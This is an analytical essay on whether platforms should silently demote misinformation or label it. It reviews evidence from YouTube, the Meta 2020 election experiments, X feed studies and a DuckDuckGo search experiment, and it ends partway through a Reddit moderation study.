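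None of these studies measures what the policy achieves today. The best recent figures describe how common misinformation is on YouTube, however viewers reach it. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that false or misleading posts rose from about 8.5% to about 12% of its YouTube samples, weighted by exposure. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) puts the share at about 27% when it also counts abusive posts and posts that support a false narrative without making a false claim. These figures make it unlikely that the policy has nearly eliminated the problem, but they do not show that it failed, since nobody knows how high they would be without it.

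### Sharing on Twitter and Reddit

YouTube's recommender does not control links on other sites, but demotion could still reduce sharing there, because people cannot share a video they never came across. Buntain and colleagues tested this with 242 days of data from around the January 2019 announcement. For each group of videos they fitted the model

ln(gₜ + 1) = β₁ ln(vₜ + 1) + β₂ ln(gₜ₋₁ + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

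where gₜ is the number of videos from the group that people shared on day t, and vₜ is the number of all YouTube videos shared that day. T is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it, so β₃ captures a sudden jump or drop. The variable d counts the days since the announcement, so β₄ captures a gradual change.

| Videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos from Faddoul and colleagues' data | Gradual fall | Gradual fall |
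| Videos from politically extreme channels | Gradual fall | Gradual fall |
| All videos from conspiracy-oriented channels | No clear change | Sudden rise of about 16% |
| Mainstream news | Gradual rise | Sudden and gradual rise |

Sharing of the conspiracy videos fell by about 0.7% a day, a rate that would halve it in 100 days. Sharing of videos from the politically extreme channels fell by about 0.3% a day.

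The timing alone cannot prove that YouTube caused these declines. Videos usually attract less sharing as they age, and many in the first group probably dated from the boom of late 2018. The result for the politically extreme channels is more persuasive because they kept posting new videos, so age does not explain their decline. Another study cited by Buntain and colleagues found that those channels' share of YouTube's recommendations dropped from 7.8% to 0.4% within February 2019.

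The rise on Reddit is awkward for YouTube. Buntain and colleagues suggest that conspiracy channels may have switched to milder videos that escaped demotion, or that YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos in its recommendations with others from the same channels. They also caution that they measured shares, not views. Still, their results weaken one part of the case against demoting videos without warning users, because demotion on one site may well spare people from coming across some of those videos without a warning on other sites.

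### Why YouTube hesitated to add warnings

By 2022 the company acknowledged that links were a problem. In his post, Mohan considered disabling the share button on borderline videos or breaking links to them, but he worried that this would restrict viewers too much. He argued that sharing a link is an active choice, unlike watching whatever the site suggests. A broken link would also hinder a researcher or journalist who embeds a video to criticise it.

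He then raised the idea of an interstitial, a screen warning that a borderline video may contain misinformation, for people who open the video through a link or an embedded player. YouTube already used such screens for violent and age-restricted videos. The post announced neither measure, and the current help page on borderline content mentions neither. In an interview with Platformer the same week, *YouTube's Neal Mohan on the next phase of the misinformation fight*, Mohan doubted that an interstitial would be enough and asked, "Does it actually change anything?"

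The interview recalls *Plandemic*, a film of false claims about Covid-19 that reached 8 million views in May 2020 before YouTube deleted it. Those views came largely from sharing in Facebook groups rather than from YouTube's recommendations. Demoting the film could have done little to reduce that audience, whereas an interstitial warning would have appeared each time someone followed a link to it.

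Mohan raised his worry about drawing attention to obscure claims in a different part of the post. Reliable sources may not yet have published anything about a new rumour, so YouTube was considering a disclaimer, on a video or above search results, to warn that good information was lacking. The company had to weigh whether such a label might publicise a topic that would otherwise not have spread.

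The argument is plausible for a notice that people see while browsing or that news outlets might report. It is much weaker for a warning screen before a borderline video, because only people who have already clicked on the video see it. A label above search results likewise reaches only people who typed in the query. Some of them might spread the claim further by sharing a screenshot, but Mohan offered no data on how often that happens.

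The evidence on this point is inconclusive. Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation*, found that Trump's tweets with warning labels spread further than those without. That fits the argument that warnings draw attention, but Twitter may have labelled the tweets most likely to spread. The tweets also came from a sitting president, so they were already prominent.

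A label could also do harm by sending curious viewers to a search engine. In five experiments, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources, as Mohan described happening with new rumours. This is a good reason to put the correct information in the label itself, or to delay the label until that information exists. Reliable material about the flat earth is already plentiful, so the finding is a poor reason to leave those videos unlabelled.

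YouTube could test its worry by showing a label to a random half of a borderline video's viewers and comparing how often each half shares the video or searches for its claim.

### Fact-checks and viewer notes since 2025

The company has since moved further away from labeling videos with fact-check verdicts. In 2022 it agreed to work with European fact-checkers under the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, but it withdrew from that part of the code in January 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments*. Search Engine Journal's *Google Rejects EU's Call For Fact-Checking In Search & YouTube* reports that Google told the EU it would neither add fact-checks to YouTube videos nor use them to rank or remove videos. Google's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the first half of 2025 lists all four fact-checking commitments as "Not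 subscribed".

Maldita.es (2025), a Spanish fact-checking organisation, objected that videos promoting false cancer cures sometimes draw millions of views without any warning from YouTube. This is close to the main concern about silent demotion, although a video with millions of views may not have been demoted either. The withdrawal also had few legal consequences. The code became part of the framework of the EU's Digital Services Act in July 2025, but the European Commission describes it as a benchmark for companies that adhere to its commitments, and companies choose which commitments to sign.

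YouTube has meanwhile let some viewers write notes on videos, in a pilot it announced in June 2024 in *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos*. As of March 2026, according to YouTube's *Write notes on videos*, only people in the United States could write notes, and only in English, although viewers elsewhere might see them. A note can be up to 600 characters, which is enough to explain what is wrong with a claim.

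Unlike Community Notes, which other users rate, YouTube's notes go to third-party evaluators, the same people who give the company feedback on its search results and recommendations. YouTube is more likely to publish a note when evaluators who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. Notes could supply the explanation that YouTube's models do not provide. But someone has to watch a video to write a note on it, and demoted videos have fewer viewers. A published note also does not reveal whether YouTube has demoted the video.

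### The objection from hidden influence

Another objection is that silent demotion wrongs viewers even when it improves their beliefs. It usually starts from *Do Not Recommend?* (2022) by Tarleton Gillespie, a scholar of media and technology. Gillespie argues that public debate has focused on deleting posts and overlooked demotion, which he calls reduction. Platforms use classifiers to identify material that breaks no rule and then show it to fewer people. Because this shapes what the public sees, Gillespie considers it a form of content moderation that deserves its own scrutiny.

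That scrutiny is difficult because YouTube does not tell viewers when it demotes a video. Viewers can notice a deleted video because it leaves a dead link, but they cannot notice a recommendation that never appeared. Buntain and colleagues point out that the public must trust YouTube not to demote legitimate videos that threaten its business, such as ones calling for regulation of social media. Philosophers call this kind of influence manipulation, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define in *Online Manipulation* as hidden influence that covertly subverts a person's power to decide.

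Defenders of demotion can reply that every recommender influences people in ways they cannot see. YouTube has to put some videos first, and viewers know as little about why a cookery video appeared as about why a hoax did not. The announcement of the borderline policy also mentioned that YouTube had already demoted videos with misleading titles, which few people would call manipulation. This is a reasonable reply, but viewers had complained about misleading titles, so demoting those videos gave them more of what they wanted. When YouTube demotes a conspiracy video that a viewer would happily watch, it overrides the viewer's preference for the sake of accuracy.

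Demotion also does not fit the definition of manipulation very well. Susser and colleagues mean influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, such as an advertisement that targets someone who is lonely. Leaving a video out of a list does not exploit such a weakness, and the viewer can still search for it. "Manipulation" therefore seems too strong a word for what YouTube does.

The company can also say that its policy is no secret, since it announced the policy and publishes the evaluators' guidelines. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), Luc Bovens distinguishes between being open about the type of influence an institution uses and making each instance of that influence detectable to anyone who is watchful. YouTube is open about the type, but even a watchful viewer cannot tell from a video's page whether YouTube has demoted the video.

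The remaining objection is therefore narrower than the charge of manipulation, and a small notice on the page of each demoted video would largely meet it. The notice would not restore any recommendations, so demotion would still reduce exposure to the video. Its main drawback is that it would help uploaders learn what triggers demotion and work around it. That drawback may be modest, because YouTube already shows uploaders, though not ordinary viewers, how people find their videos, and a determined uploader can see when traffic from recommendations disappears.

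### Whether users would rather be informed

Survey evidence suggests that people are more willing to accept labels than demotion. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023) asked a politically balanced panel whether platforms should add an informational label to each of 368 news articles, reduce its distribution, or remove it. Labels had majority support for the most articles, reduced distribution for fewer, and removal for the fewest. The raters disagreed about many of the articles.

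Conservatives and liberals wanted action on similar numbers of articles, though each side favoured somewhat more action against sources associated with the other. A platform that demotes content without telling users avoids public arguments about these decisions, but it loses the chance to show critics that it treats both sides alike.

The survey does not show that people oppose demotion, since someone may well want a platform to both label a hoax and demote it. The panel did not vote on whether platforms should disclose demotions. The survey also cannot show whether labels or demotion works better, since people may like labels for seeming mild.

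### Whom the EU's rules protect

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to send a user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts something the user has posted, including by demoting it. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools, and explain how the user can challenge the decision. The requirement applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details, and it does not cover deceptive commercial material posted in bulk.

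Article 17 requires a statement only for the person who supplied the content. People who have already watched the video, or who later open it through a link, have no right to one, so even full compliance would leave viewers as uninformed as before.

The wording of Article 17 does not settle whether it protects the uploaders of borderline videos. The article applies when a service restricts content because it is illegal or incompatible with the service's terms and conditions. YouTube says borderline videos do not quite break its rules, so it could argue that the article does not cover demoting them. An uploader could answer that a written policy of demoting a class of videos is part of the service's terms, whatever YouTube calls it.

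The voluntary code has a similar promise to inform users when a platform labels or demotes their content for breaking its misinformation policies. YouTube signed it. In its report for the first half of 2025, Google addresses this promise by describing strikes, removals, age restrictions and appeals, but does not mention notices of demotion.

For viewers, Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommenders and any options users have for changing them. They must explain which criteria matter most in what they suggest, and why. A platform can meet this requirement with a general description of its system, without identifying any demoted videos. In its March 2026 report on the code's similar commitment, Google lists viewing history, searches, subscriptions and likes among the signals that shape recommendations. It adds that evaluators help YouTube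 raise high-quality videos on some topics, but does not mention there that YouTube recommends borderline videos less.

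## Facebook and Instagram in 2020: less false content, unchanged beliefs

The studies of YouTube measured recommendations, shares and viewing time, but not viewers' beliefs. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reduced how much some users saw from sources that had repeatedly published falsehoods, and surveyed those users about their beliefs. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* that exposure to these sources fell by about 70% and that beliefs did not measurably change.

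The experiment fits two views. Critics of silent demotion can take it as evidence that hiding a false claim doesn't stop people from believing it, and people who think the alarm about misinformation is overdone can argue that such claims had little effect on beliefs in the first place.

### Whose posts disappeared

Nearly 16,000 adults agreed to take part in the experiment. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, half had feeds without posts from untrustworthy sources, while the other half kept their usual feeds. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade-press report, a source counted as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes based on fact-checkers' ratings. The rule covered Facebook pages and groups, web domains and Instagram accounts.

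The researchers therefore filtered posts by source rather than by individual claim. They withheld all posts from pages with two strikes, including accurate ones, but the feed still included false posts from pages with no strikes. Other users could still see the withheld posts, so this was a strong form of demotion rather than deletion.

Unlike ordinary users, participants knew they had joined a study, which hinted that their feeds might be altered. Otherwise the treatment was close to silent demotion, because it only removed posts and did not label or correct claims people had already seen.

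### Why exposure fell by both 70% and 54%

AdNews gives the average number of times a day that participants saw something from an untrustworthy source.

| Platform | Usual feed | Posts withheld | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.6 | 2.6 | 54% |
| Instagram | 22.9 | 10.6 | 54% |

These falls are well short of 70%, probably because the 70% covers only what people saw in their feeds. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues call it "feed-based exposure", and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, describes it as the fall in the targeted feeds. People can still see posts withheld from their feeds by opening a page or group directly.

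If the daily totals include such visits, the two figures are compatible. A fall of 3.0 views on Facebook would be 70% of about 4.3 feed views, and the other 1.3 views would have come from elsewhere and not changed. The same calculation for Instagram gives 17.6 feed views out of 22.9. Both platforms would then have got 77% of these views from the feed. That match is slightly suspicious because people use the two platforms so differently, so the way the researchers averaged across users may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

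The 54% matters more for belief, because a false claim can mislead people wherever they read it. The change was small in absolute terms. By Rizoiu's count, the treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, and 12 of roughly 1,050 on Instagram. Over the 91 days, that is about 270 posts per person on Facebook and 1,100 on Instagram.

### A minority of accounts saw most of it

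Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also measured exposure for all active US adults, covering 231 million accounts on Facebook and 200 million on Instagram. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw.

Exposure to untrustworthy sources was concentrated among a minority of users. On Facebook, 23% of users, or 53 million accounts, received about 80% of it, so on average they saw about 13 times as much as other users. On Instagram, 11% of users received 80%, or about 32 times as much on average as other users. Among the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources made up at least 14% of everything they saw. Rizoiu cites a higher figure for the most exposed 2.5%, about 60%, but it covers only political and social content from pages and groups.

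Most of the exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow rather than from recommendations or reshared posts. A policy like YouTube's, which may keep recommending borderline videos to a channel's subscribers, would have left much of this exposure in place. The experiment withheld even posts by followed sources, so it was a fair test of what a platform could achieve by overriding users' choices.

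### Ten outcomes and no detectable change

The researchers registered ten outcomes for each platform in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient ones. The outcomes included belief in false claims, discernment, political polarisation, trust in the media and attitudes to the election. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on any of them. They also found none among people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand, though those estimates are less precise.

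How much this null result rules out depends on how small an effect the experiment could have picked up. Suppose, for a rough idea, that the participants divided evenly between the two platforms, so that each comparison had about 4,000 people on either side. The 95% margin of error on a difference between the groups would then be

1.96 × √(1/4,000 + 1/4,000) ≈ 0.04 standard deviations

Weighting the answers to match the wider population would widen this margin. The experiment would probably still have detected an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which most social scientists would call small. This gives good reason to doubt that untrustworthy sources were shifting the average user's beliefs by more than that over three months.

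The experiment could easily have failed to detect a smaller effect. Suppose 30% of people believe a hypothetical false claim, 5% of participants would have seen it through untrustworthy sources, and seeing it makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to believe it. If the treatment prevented 54% of those encounters, average belief would fall by 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.54, or 0.27 percentage points. With 4,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 2 points. Researchers would need roughly 450,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. Across all 231 million Facebook accounts, the same change would still mean more than 600,000 fewer people believing the claim.

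Heavy consumers are the group that matters most, but looking only at them shrinks the sample even as it raises the expected effect. If half of them would have seen the claim, the expected fall becomes 2.7 points. But if they made up a fifth of the participants, the margin of error would grow to about 4.5 points. The null result for this group is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues conclude only that such changes in exposure are "unlikely to have immediate effects on attitudes and beliefs". AdNews went much further, reporting in its headline that the cut "changed nothing".

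### What unchanged beliefs can mean

Critics of silent demotion would have predicted this result. Most participants had presumably used Facebook or Instagram for years before September 2020, and the experiment gave them no reason to give up any beliefs they had already picked up from untrustworthy sources. The laboratory work on continued influence is consistent with this explanation.

The rival explanation is that the posts had created few false beliefs to begin with. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the authors, leans towards this view in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*. Wojcieszak argues that most people take little interest in politics and see little of this material, and that those who do see it already hold strong views that may lead them to seek it out.

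Other evidence supports Wojcieszak. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans, one through the 2020 election and one through the Covid-19 pandemic, and combined their survey answers with records of their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. However, the study looked at social media use in general, and most use involves hardly any misinformation, so it provides little evidence about the minority who see a lot.

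The two explanations predict different results for new claims. Participants had no earlier belief in a rumour that first appeared in November 2020, and the treatment kept many of them from seeing it on the platform. If both groups believed it equally, that would suggest that the withheld posts had little influence, or that people heard the rumour anyway from television or friends. If the treatment reduced belief in new rumours but not in old ones, that would favour the explanation given by critics of demotion. A single score for belief in false claims combines old and new rumours, so it cannot distinguish between these results.

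The second explanation does not justify demoting false content without warning users. If people already believe a post's claim before they see it, demoting the post prevents little. In the worked example, a label did better than demotion once more than a third of the later audience already held the belief, and Wojcieszak's description suggests that the share may well be higher than that among the audience for untrustworthy sources. But labels are least likely to persuade people with strong, well-formed views.

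The experiment cannot show whether withholding posts or labelling them works better, because it had no group that saw the posts with added labels. Rizoiu notes that Meta's matching software had spread fact-checkers' verdicts to about 180 million labelled pieces of content during 2020, so people in both groups may have seen warnings on some posts. The experiment therefore compared withholding untrustworthy sources with leaving them in a feed that already had some labels. A cleaner design would randomly assign people to four groups: usual feed, posts withheld, posts labelled, and posts withheld with a correction sent to anyone who had seen them earlier.

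### Objections to the experiment

Rizoiu calls the study good science but worries that platforms will use it to excuse themselves. One objection is that the control group was using an altered version of Facebook. From around early November, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of falsehoods for all users. Rizoiu cites a later re-analysis of one companion study, which estimated that these measures cut untrustworthy content's share of a normal feed by about 24%. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of further reducing false content on a platform where Meta had already reduced it.

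The objection is sound, but it doesn't change the result much. Assuming the measures applied from the first day, the gap between the groups on Facebook would have been about 4 views a day without them, instead of 3. The measures began several weeks into the experiment, so the true figure is lower, and even a gap of 4 posts out of 250 is small.

Rizoiu argues that removing 1% of a feed for three months is unlikely to shift attitudes that people have formed over decades and share with their families and communities. Defenders of the experiment can answer that this was the change a platform could actually make. Withholding every post from every source with two strikes is already drastic, and if it achieves so little, a milder demotion should achieve less. This is a good argument about what Meta would have gained by adopting the policy for three months, but a poor one about what years of exposure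 had done or what years of demotion might do.

Participants also had to volunteer, and volunteers are unusual. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitations for a companion study agreed to take part. Those volunteers who kept their usual feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user. Researchers can weight the results by age, ideology or activity, but not by traits they have not measured, such as a distrust of researchers that keeps conspiracy-minded people from signing up.

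Some critics doubt the research because of Meta's involvement. Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former employees, and Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, appointed by the project to monitor its independence, judged the first studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking" but also thought that Meta had limited the researchers' independence by setting the agenda. His criticism concerns the choice of research questions more than the accuracy of the findings.

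Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes an effect that experiments on individual feeds cannot capture. People learn to post the kinds of messages that ranking rewards, which gradually changes the supply for everyone. A publisher that lost a few thousand readers to this experiment would not have noticed. If Meta had withheld its posts from all 231 million accounts, the publisher might have changed its output or gone out of business. The null result does not weaken this argument for demotion, and labels would have the same effect only if they put readers off.

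### The misleading posts that nobody flagged

The most damaging objection is that the experiment removed only what fact-checkers had caught. Rizoiu reports that Meta's partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Software matched those verdicts to copies, but a source with fewer than two strikes still counted as trustworthy. The finding that exposure was rare therefore covers only exposure to detected repeat offenders.

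Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much such a system can miss. They ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how reading about Covid-19 vaccines changed the intention to get vaccinated. With crowdsourced ratings and machine learning, they then predicted the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook. The total effect of a group of links is

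v₁e₁ + v₂e₂ + v₃e₃ + …

where each v is the number of views a link received per user and each e is the change in intention that one view causes.

According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, links flagged by fact-checkers lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that were sceptical of vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Flagged links did more harm per view, so the unflagged links must have had more than 46 times as many views.

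Much of this unflagged material was accurate but incomplete. CIDRAP's example is a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died after being vaccinated. In MIT Sloan's (2024) account of the research, misleading stories from mainstream news outlets mattered more than outright fake news.

The figure of 46 depends on the assumption that an article shown in a survey has the same effect as one that a person scrolls past on a phone. It also concerns intentions about one vaccine campaign, so it should not be used for election rumours.

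For the 2020 experiment, the estimate supports Rizoiu, because it suggests that Meta's system could leave most of the harm in place. But it also supports the view that flagged content does little. An effect of 0.05 points is far too small for an experiment with 16,000 people to detect, so on this estimate a null result is expected.

Demotion and labels, as platforms normally use them, are poorly suited to a true story about a death after vaccination. Fact-checkers cannot rate the story as false, and hiding it would suppress accurate news. A note explaining how rare such deaths are, and whether the vaccine caused this one, would avoid these problems. Demotion cannot add that context, since it only changes how many people see the story.

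### Removing reshared posts

A companion experiment used a much blunter method that didn't require anyone to judge posts. For three months around the same election, Facebook stopped showing one group of volunteers any posts that friends, groups or pages had reshared. Reshares help material go viral, so the researchers expected removing them to reduce inflammatory content, but also to leave people knowing less about the campaign.

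Removing reshares reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, from 6.2% to 2.5% according to Iyer. It also reduced political news of every kind, because people reshare good reporting too. Participants without reshares knew less about recent news than those who still had them. This difference was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users as a whole, so the loss is well supported among the volunteers, but it is uncertain whether it extends to other users.

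Removing reshares did not detectably change volunteers' belief in various factual claims, their polarisation, their trust in the media or their belief that the election was legitimate. It therefore gave them no measurable protection against falsehoods and may have left them worse informed. Withholding posts from sources with two strikes is far more selective and should remove less real news from users' feeds, though some of those sources' posts were accurate. The reshare result is stronger evidence against designs that hold back posts with certain traits, such as emotional language, without checking whether they are true.

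In another companion experiment, Facebook gave people a chronological feed instead of its usual ranking. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, but polarisation and knowledge of the news did not change. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on Facebook, so the number of untrustworthy posts they saw may not have risen at all. If it did rise, the result would be good evidence that such content has little influence, because the extra posts reached people who had not yet seen them.

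### Hiding political leaders' posts on X

One recent experiment did find that changing a feed affected what people believed. For *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) built a phone app that volunteers used to read their own X timelines. Some saw their usual feed, some had posts by political leaders hidden, and some had posts mentioning those leaders hidden as well. Participants knew the researchers would modify their feeds and took part for 28 days around the 2024 US election.

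Both changes reduced exposure to low-credibility content. Participants were tested before and after the changes: they judged ten widely circulated claims and a set of headlines with pictures, and answered questions about recent events. The table gives the estimates from the *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect* in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Leaders' posts hidden | Posts mentioning leaders hidden too |
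|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility to political rumours | −0.42 (−0.60 to −0.23) | −0.42 (−0.61 to −0.24) |
| Susceptibility to misleading headlines with pictures | −0.66 (−0.83 to −0.48) | −0.68 (−0.86 to −0.50) |
| Knowledge of international news | +0.48 (+0.29 to +0.66) | +0.32 (+0.14 to +0.51) |
| Knowledge of US news | +0.28 (+0.10 to +0.47) | +0.24 (+0.05 to +0.43) |

These effects are much larger than any that the Meta experiments could have missed. A plausible reason is that prominent politicians reach huge audiences, their followers trust them, and a system that counts strikes may never affect them. Hiding their posts could therefore remove influential claims that the 2020 experiment left in the feed.

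The design gives strong reasons for caution, though. Jaidka and colleagues recruited in two phases. In the first, they randomly assigned people to the usual feed or to a treatment that this study does not report. In the second, they assigned new people to one of the two treatments in the table, and none to the usual feed. Comparing either treatment with the usual feed therefore means comparing people who joined at different times during an election campaign, and random assignment does not make those groups comparable. About half of those who completed the first survey had dropped out by the last one, at similar rates in all three groups.

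Before the experiment, the two treatment groups averaged 3.06 and 3.03 on the headlines with pictures, while the control group averaged 2.54. Jaidka and colleagues analysed the change in each person's score, so if all three groups had finished with the same average, the control group would have gained about half a point relative to the others. The analysis would have shown this as a sizeable effect even if hiding the posts had done nothing.

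The direction of the effect is also unclear. The supplement defines the headline score so that a higher value means greater accuracy, but it describes a negative estimate as lower susceptibility. Unless the researchers reversed the scale before this analysis, the estimate means that the treatment groups became less accurate relative to the control group. The direction of the gains in news knowledge is clear, because the treatment groups started ahead and their lead grew, but those gains still depend on comparing people from different phases.

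Jaidka and colleagues matched participants on their initial characteristics and checked whether recruitment timing affected the results. These checks help, but the second phase still lacked a control group. The study is a reason to test the idea again, but the null results from Meta should stand until someone repeats the experiment with all the groups recruited together.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that feeds can change people's minds. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their political opinions more conservative. The study concerns opinions, not false beliefs, but its results make it hard to argue that a few weeks of altered ranking never matter.

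The results may differ because of the platform, the year or the kind of content that X promoted. They may also differ because this switch showed people a new selection of posts, whereas the untrustworthy-sources experiment removed posts that people had long been seeing. If people keep opinions they formed through a feed after the feed changes, adding posts could change their minds even where removing those posts later does not reverse the effect.

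## Demotion, warning panels and source ratings tested in real use

The Meta experiment measured people's beliefs, but it had no group that saw labels instead of losing posts. The search engine DuckDuckGo and academics used real searches to compare demotion with several ways of informing people. Their report, *It's the Algorithm* (2023), found that demotion halved clicks on misinformation sites and that informing people made no significant difference to those clicks, but the researchers did not measure beliefs.

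### Nine treatments on live search pages

The experiment ran for twelve weeks from 18 January 2023. It included a results page if the search contained a word connected with Russia or Ukraine, the user was not looking for a particular website, and at least one listed misinformation site appeared in the results. These criteria yielded 463,024 pages in six languages and ten countries.

The list had eleven sites, including RT, Sputnik and Pravda.ru. Independent assessors had judged all of them to be under the Russian government's editorial control, and at least three organisations that assess journalism had rated the sites' standards as extremely low.

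DuckDuckGo randomly assigned each page to a control condition or one of nine treatments. Two of these lowered the rank of every listed site by a random amount. In the strong version, the amount came from a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of the drops were between 5 and 11. The weak version had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Users saw no notice of the demotion on the page, although DuckDuckGo's help pages explained in general terms how it ranks news sites.

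Six treatments were information panels, each showing one of three messages either above the search results or beside them. Each message quoted Wikipedia's article on the 2022 invasion and linked to it. One gave the number of Ukrainians who had fled, and another reported that the United Nations had demanded a Russian withdrawal. The third, which the researchers classed as a warning, mentioned mass arrests and censorship in Russia. The ninth treatment was a news module, which showed a row of headlines about the search topic at the top of the page.

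| Treatment | Clicks on listed sites | Clicks on news |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.84% of pages | – |
| Strong demotion | 2.90% of pages | Small rise |
| Weak demotion | About 4.15% of pages | Small rise |
| Refugee and United Nations panels | No significant change | No significant change |
| Warning panels | No significant change | Rise of under 0.5% |
| News module | No significant change | Rise of 40% |

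Users whose pages had demoted results were not significantly more likely to leave without clicking anything. Strong demotion reduced clicks on the listed sites in every week of the study. The reduction was significant in seven of the ten countries, but not in Australia, France or Ukraine.

Demotion worked because searchers mostly chose from the top of the page, picking one of the first three results 62% of the time. On average, each place further down cut the odds of a click on a listed site by 26%. If that rate applied at every position, a drop of eight places would cut the odds by 1 − 0.74⁸, or 91%, but clicks actually fell by only about half. Rank may matter less further down the page, or some people may keep scrolling until they find RT, in which case demotion only inconveniences them.

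The null result for the panels is fairly precise. If the ten conditions had about 46,000 pages each, the experiment could probably have detected a fall from 5.84% to about 5.4%. Users also clicked a panel's link on fewer than three pages per thousand. The 40% figure for the news module is less certain, because an error lost the module's click data for roughly the first month and the researchers had to estimate it.

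### Clicks are not beliefs

Clicks do not reliably show what users believe. Someone may click on RT only to find out what the Russian government is claiming, or may believe a false headline on the results page and never click on it. DuckDuckGo promises not to track its users, so the researchers could not survey them afterwards or tell whether two pages had gone to the same person. A user might therefore see a panel on one search and not on the next, which would make any gradual effect of the panels hard to detect.

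The experiment measured only clicks on listed sites, which also favours demotion over warnings. Demotion reduces the share of pages that lead to such a click. A warning could do the same, but it could also, or instead, make readers who click less likely to believe a false claim on the site, and the experiment didn't measure that effect.

Suppose that b is 0.3, as in the earlier worked example. For every 100,000 pages, the control condition would produce 1,752 believers, weak demotion 1,246 and strong demotion 870. A warning that left clicks unchanged but cut b by 30% would produce 1,226, slightly fewer than weak demotion, yet it would have counted as a failure in this experiment. To match strong demotion, the warning would have to cut b by half, and a few lines of text above a list of links are unlikely to have that large an effect.

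The calculation also leaves out the roughly 94% of pages on which nobody clicked a listed site. Some of those searchers may have heard elsewhere that Russia had not invaded Ukraine. Every panel contradicted that claim, while demotion could not correct anyone who already believed it. Perhaps hardly anyone read the panels, but the click data don't show whether those who did changed their minds.

Demoting low-quality sources in search results might prevent some false beliefs. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found that searching online could lead people to believe false articles, and that this harm was concentrated among people who got low-quality results. In one of their experiments, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. But the researchers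 did not vary the ranking, and people who got worse results may have differed in other ways, such as the search terms they used.

### Should platforms inform people less?

*It's the Algorithm* concludes that research and platform priorities "should shift away from informative interventions" and towards changes in ranking. The advice to researchers is sound. Of the 272 papers on countermeasures that the study reviewed, 202 tested factual corrections and none were experiments on demotion.

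The evidence does not fully support the advice to platforms, because the panels were a weak form of warning. They appeared on the page but were not attached to any result. Even the one classed as a warning did not mention RT or mark any link as unreliable. To benefit from it, a searcher had to infer that Russian news about the war was censored, then recognise that a particular link led to a Russian outlet. A notice beside the link could have stated this directly. Survey experiments generally find that labels on false items reduce belief in them, and the study's literature review mentions large effects from interstitials.

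The choice of sites also made demotion unusually easy. The researchers had a list of sites to demote before the experiment began, so they did not have to wait for someone to check a claim, and searches about a major war return plenty of reliable alternatives. Neither is true of a new rumour from an unknown account. The list also covered whole sites, so a click on an accurate RT article counted as a click on misinformation.

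A search engine that wants fewer people to visit known propaganda sites should therefore demote them rather than rely on a general warning panel. But the experiment doesn't justify hiding the demotion from users, because none of its nine treatments combined demotion with a notice. It therefore cannot show that telling users about a demoted link would make demotion less effective.

### When a notice changes the ranking

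The DuckDuckGo experiment treated informing people and reordering results as alternatives. On a site where readers' votes affect the ranking, a notice could inform readers and also change the ranking. Matias (2023), in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, tested this with the volunteer moderators of r/worldnews, a Reddit community that then had over 14 million members.

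The moderators listed publishers that readers often reported for inaccurate or sensational stories, including the Daily Mail and the Sun. In 1,104 discussions of these publishers' articles, software randomly posted one of two messages or none. One message asked readers to check the article and link to further evidence, and the other also suggested that they consider voting the article down. Both messages made comments more likely to include links.

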